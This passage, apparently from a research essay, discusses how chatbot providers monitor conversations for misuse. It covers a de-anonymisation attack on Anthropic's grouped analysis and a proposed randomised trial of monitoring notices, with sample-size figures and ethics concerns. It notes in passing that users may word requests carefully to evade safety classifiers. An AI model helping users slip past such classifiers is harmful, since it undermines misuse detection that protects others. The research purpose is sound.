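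When Anthropic looks for misuse itself, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. This version has caught networks of spam accounts and revealed lawful subjects that the safety classifiers wrongly flagged, such as advice on job applications. Grouped analysis protects privacy in the version that outsiders use and finds offenders in the version that only the company uses, but no existing version does both.

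Even the private version may leak users' personal information. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026, *CLIOPATRA*) attacked a copy of the system that they ran themselves. Knowing only a person's age, sex and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65 per cent of the artificial medical chats they targeted. Anthropic later gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users in the data from the 2026 studies, and the team failed. Anthropic considers attacks like the one in *CLIOPATRA* impractical because outsiders learn only afterwards which weeks a study covered. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside research partners, or people who know them, could learn more than that. The risk to any one user is probably small today, but it grows with the number of outsiders who help design studies.

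It is also unknown whether grouped analysis reassures users. The company still stores the conversations, and a machine still reads them. Karpa's promise of confidentiality had no effect, and a promise to look only at groups is harder to understand.

### A trial of notices and warnings

A provider could settle much of this with a trial that randomly assigned accounts to three groups. One group would see a monitoring notice on opening the chatbot, one would see a warning whenever the software flagged a request, and one would see only the existing terms. The software would flag conversations, and staff would review them and contact the police, by the same rules for everyone, so the groups would differ only in what they were told.

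Some of the men in the Australian honeypot trials may have left because of the extra screen, regardless of its wording. Half of the flagged users in the warning group should therefore see a neutral screen with a button to continue.

The company would then count four things in each group over several months: flagged misuse, lawful questions on sensitive subjects chosen in advance, people who stop using the service, and new accounts that share a payment card or phone number with an old one. Software could count questions on abortion or extremism without anyone reading them. The company also wouldn't have to know each person's intentions, since random assignment balances them between the groups.

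Flagged misuse is the easiest of the four to misread, because deterrence and evasion can lower the count by the same amount. Suppose 1,000 people in the group without a notice attempt misuse and the software flags 900 of them, while in the notice group it flags 747. Perhaps only 830 people in the notice group tried, and the software still caught 90 per cent of them. Or perhaps all 1,000 tried but wrote more carefully, and it caught about 75 per cent.

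When the trial ended, the company could look for evasion by running a newer classifier over the stored conversations of all groups. Participants could not have adapted to this classifier, though anyone who completely disguised their purpose would evade both it and the original. The company could also detect some displacement to new accounts on its own service, but not to another provider or an open model.

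For that, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on the provider's records. The booter study used honeypots, which counted attacks regardless of which website had sold them. A provider could show the notice in some regions and not in others, then compare reports of fraud to banks and police. But fraudsters often target victims in other regions and use many tools besides one chatbot, so a real effect could easily go undetected.

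### How many people it would take

Misuse is rare, so the trial must be enormous. For a two-group comparison, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the share of people who do something without the notice, and p₁ is the share who do it with the notice. The constant 7.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5 per cent significance threshold. The table uses the figures for the imaginary company in the discussion of notices, including one misuser per 1,000 users.

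| Effect of the notice | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 17% fall in misusers flagged, after reviewers remove the false positives | 550,000 |
| The same fall, counting all flags | 7.2 million |
| 1.7% fall in misusers flagged, after reviewers remove the false positives | 60 million |
| 5% fall in people asking a sensitive lawful question | 116,000 |
| 0.5% fall in people asking a sensitive lawful question | 12 million |

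False positives raise the number of participants the trial needs thirteenfold because they far outnumber the real cases. To remove them from a group of 550,000 people, reviewers would have to read the flagged conversations of about 5,500 innocent users, the 1 per cent whom the software wrongly flags. The trial would therefore involve a fair amount of the surveillance it studies.

The warning is easier to test. The software flags people before they see either the warning or a neutral screen, so the company can compare flagged misusers in the two groups. If 60 per cent would otherwise go ahead and the warning cuts that to 43 per cent, as in the image-sharing trial, the company needs about 130 flagged misusers per group. At one misuser per 1,000 users, that means following roughly 150,000 accounts per group.

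Only a provider has that many users, controls what they see and can tell when they leave. Outside researchers could run the half of the experiment on lawful use at a smaller scale. Suppose they recruited people who already had a sensitive question, and 90 per cent would ask it without a notice. They would need about 830 people per group to detect a 5 per cent fall, to 85.5 per cent. But people may hold back less with researchers they trust, as in the Swiss study, and researchers can't recruit fraudsters through advertisements to test the effect on misuse.

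A company that tests its own notice has reasons to prefer some results over others. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* points out that researchers can't cross-check the data social media companies give them. A provider should therefore publish its analysis plan before the trial and let outsiders recompute the results. Anthropic's agreements with its three partners are a useful model because they limited the company's review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and left the partners free to publish inconvenient findings. The partners could not have run this trial, though, because each study drew a single sample of conversations and did not follow accounts over time.

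### Whether to exaggerate the monitoring

A false notice might have the strongest effect. If a company wrote "our staff read every conversation," users would be far more certain that misuse would be detected than a true notice could make them, and researchers would learn how much deterrence is possible. The Australian honeypot trials also provide precedents for deception.

But the men in those trials lost only access to pornography that did not exist. A chatbot user who believes the false notice may decide not to mention suicidal thoughts, and the company would then be harming her to measure how much the notice harms people. Researchers normally correct a deception afterwards, but here the misusers in the group would learn from the correction that the company reads far less than they feared, and everyone would have a reason to disbelieve the next notice, even a true one. A European company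 would also have trouble reconciling the false notice with its legal duty to tell people how it uses their data.

The company can get most of the scientific benefit without lying. It can vary how prominent the notice is, or which true statement users see. "Our staff may read your conversation" and "our staff read 40 in every 100,000 conversations" can describe the same practice but probably leave readers with very different estimates of the risk. The company could measure those estimates with a short survey of a few randomly chosen users in each group.

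Getting consent is harder, because asking people to join a trial of monitoring notices also reminds the control group of monitoring, which shrinks the difference the trial is meant to detect. An ethics board might accept a general statement that the company tests different versions of its messages, with a way to opt out. The board should require the company to exclude children and have outsiders check the results while the trial runs. If questions about suicide fell sharply in the notice group, the outsiders would have to stop the trial early, even though the effect on misuse would then go unmeasured.
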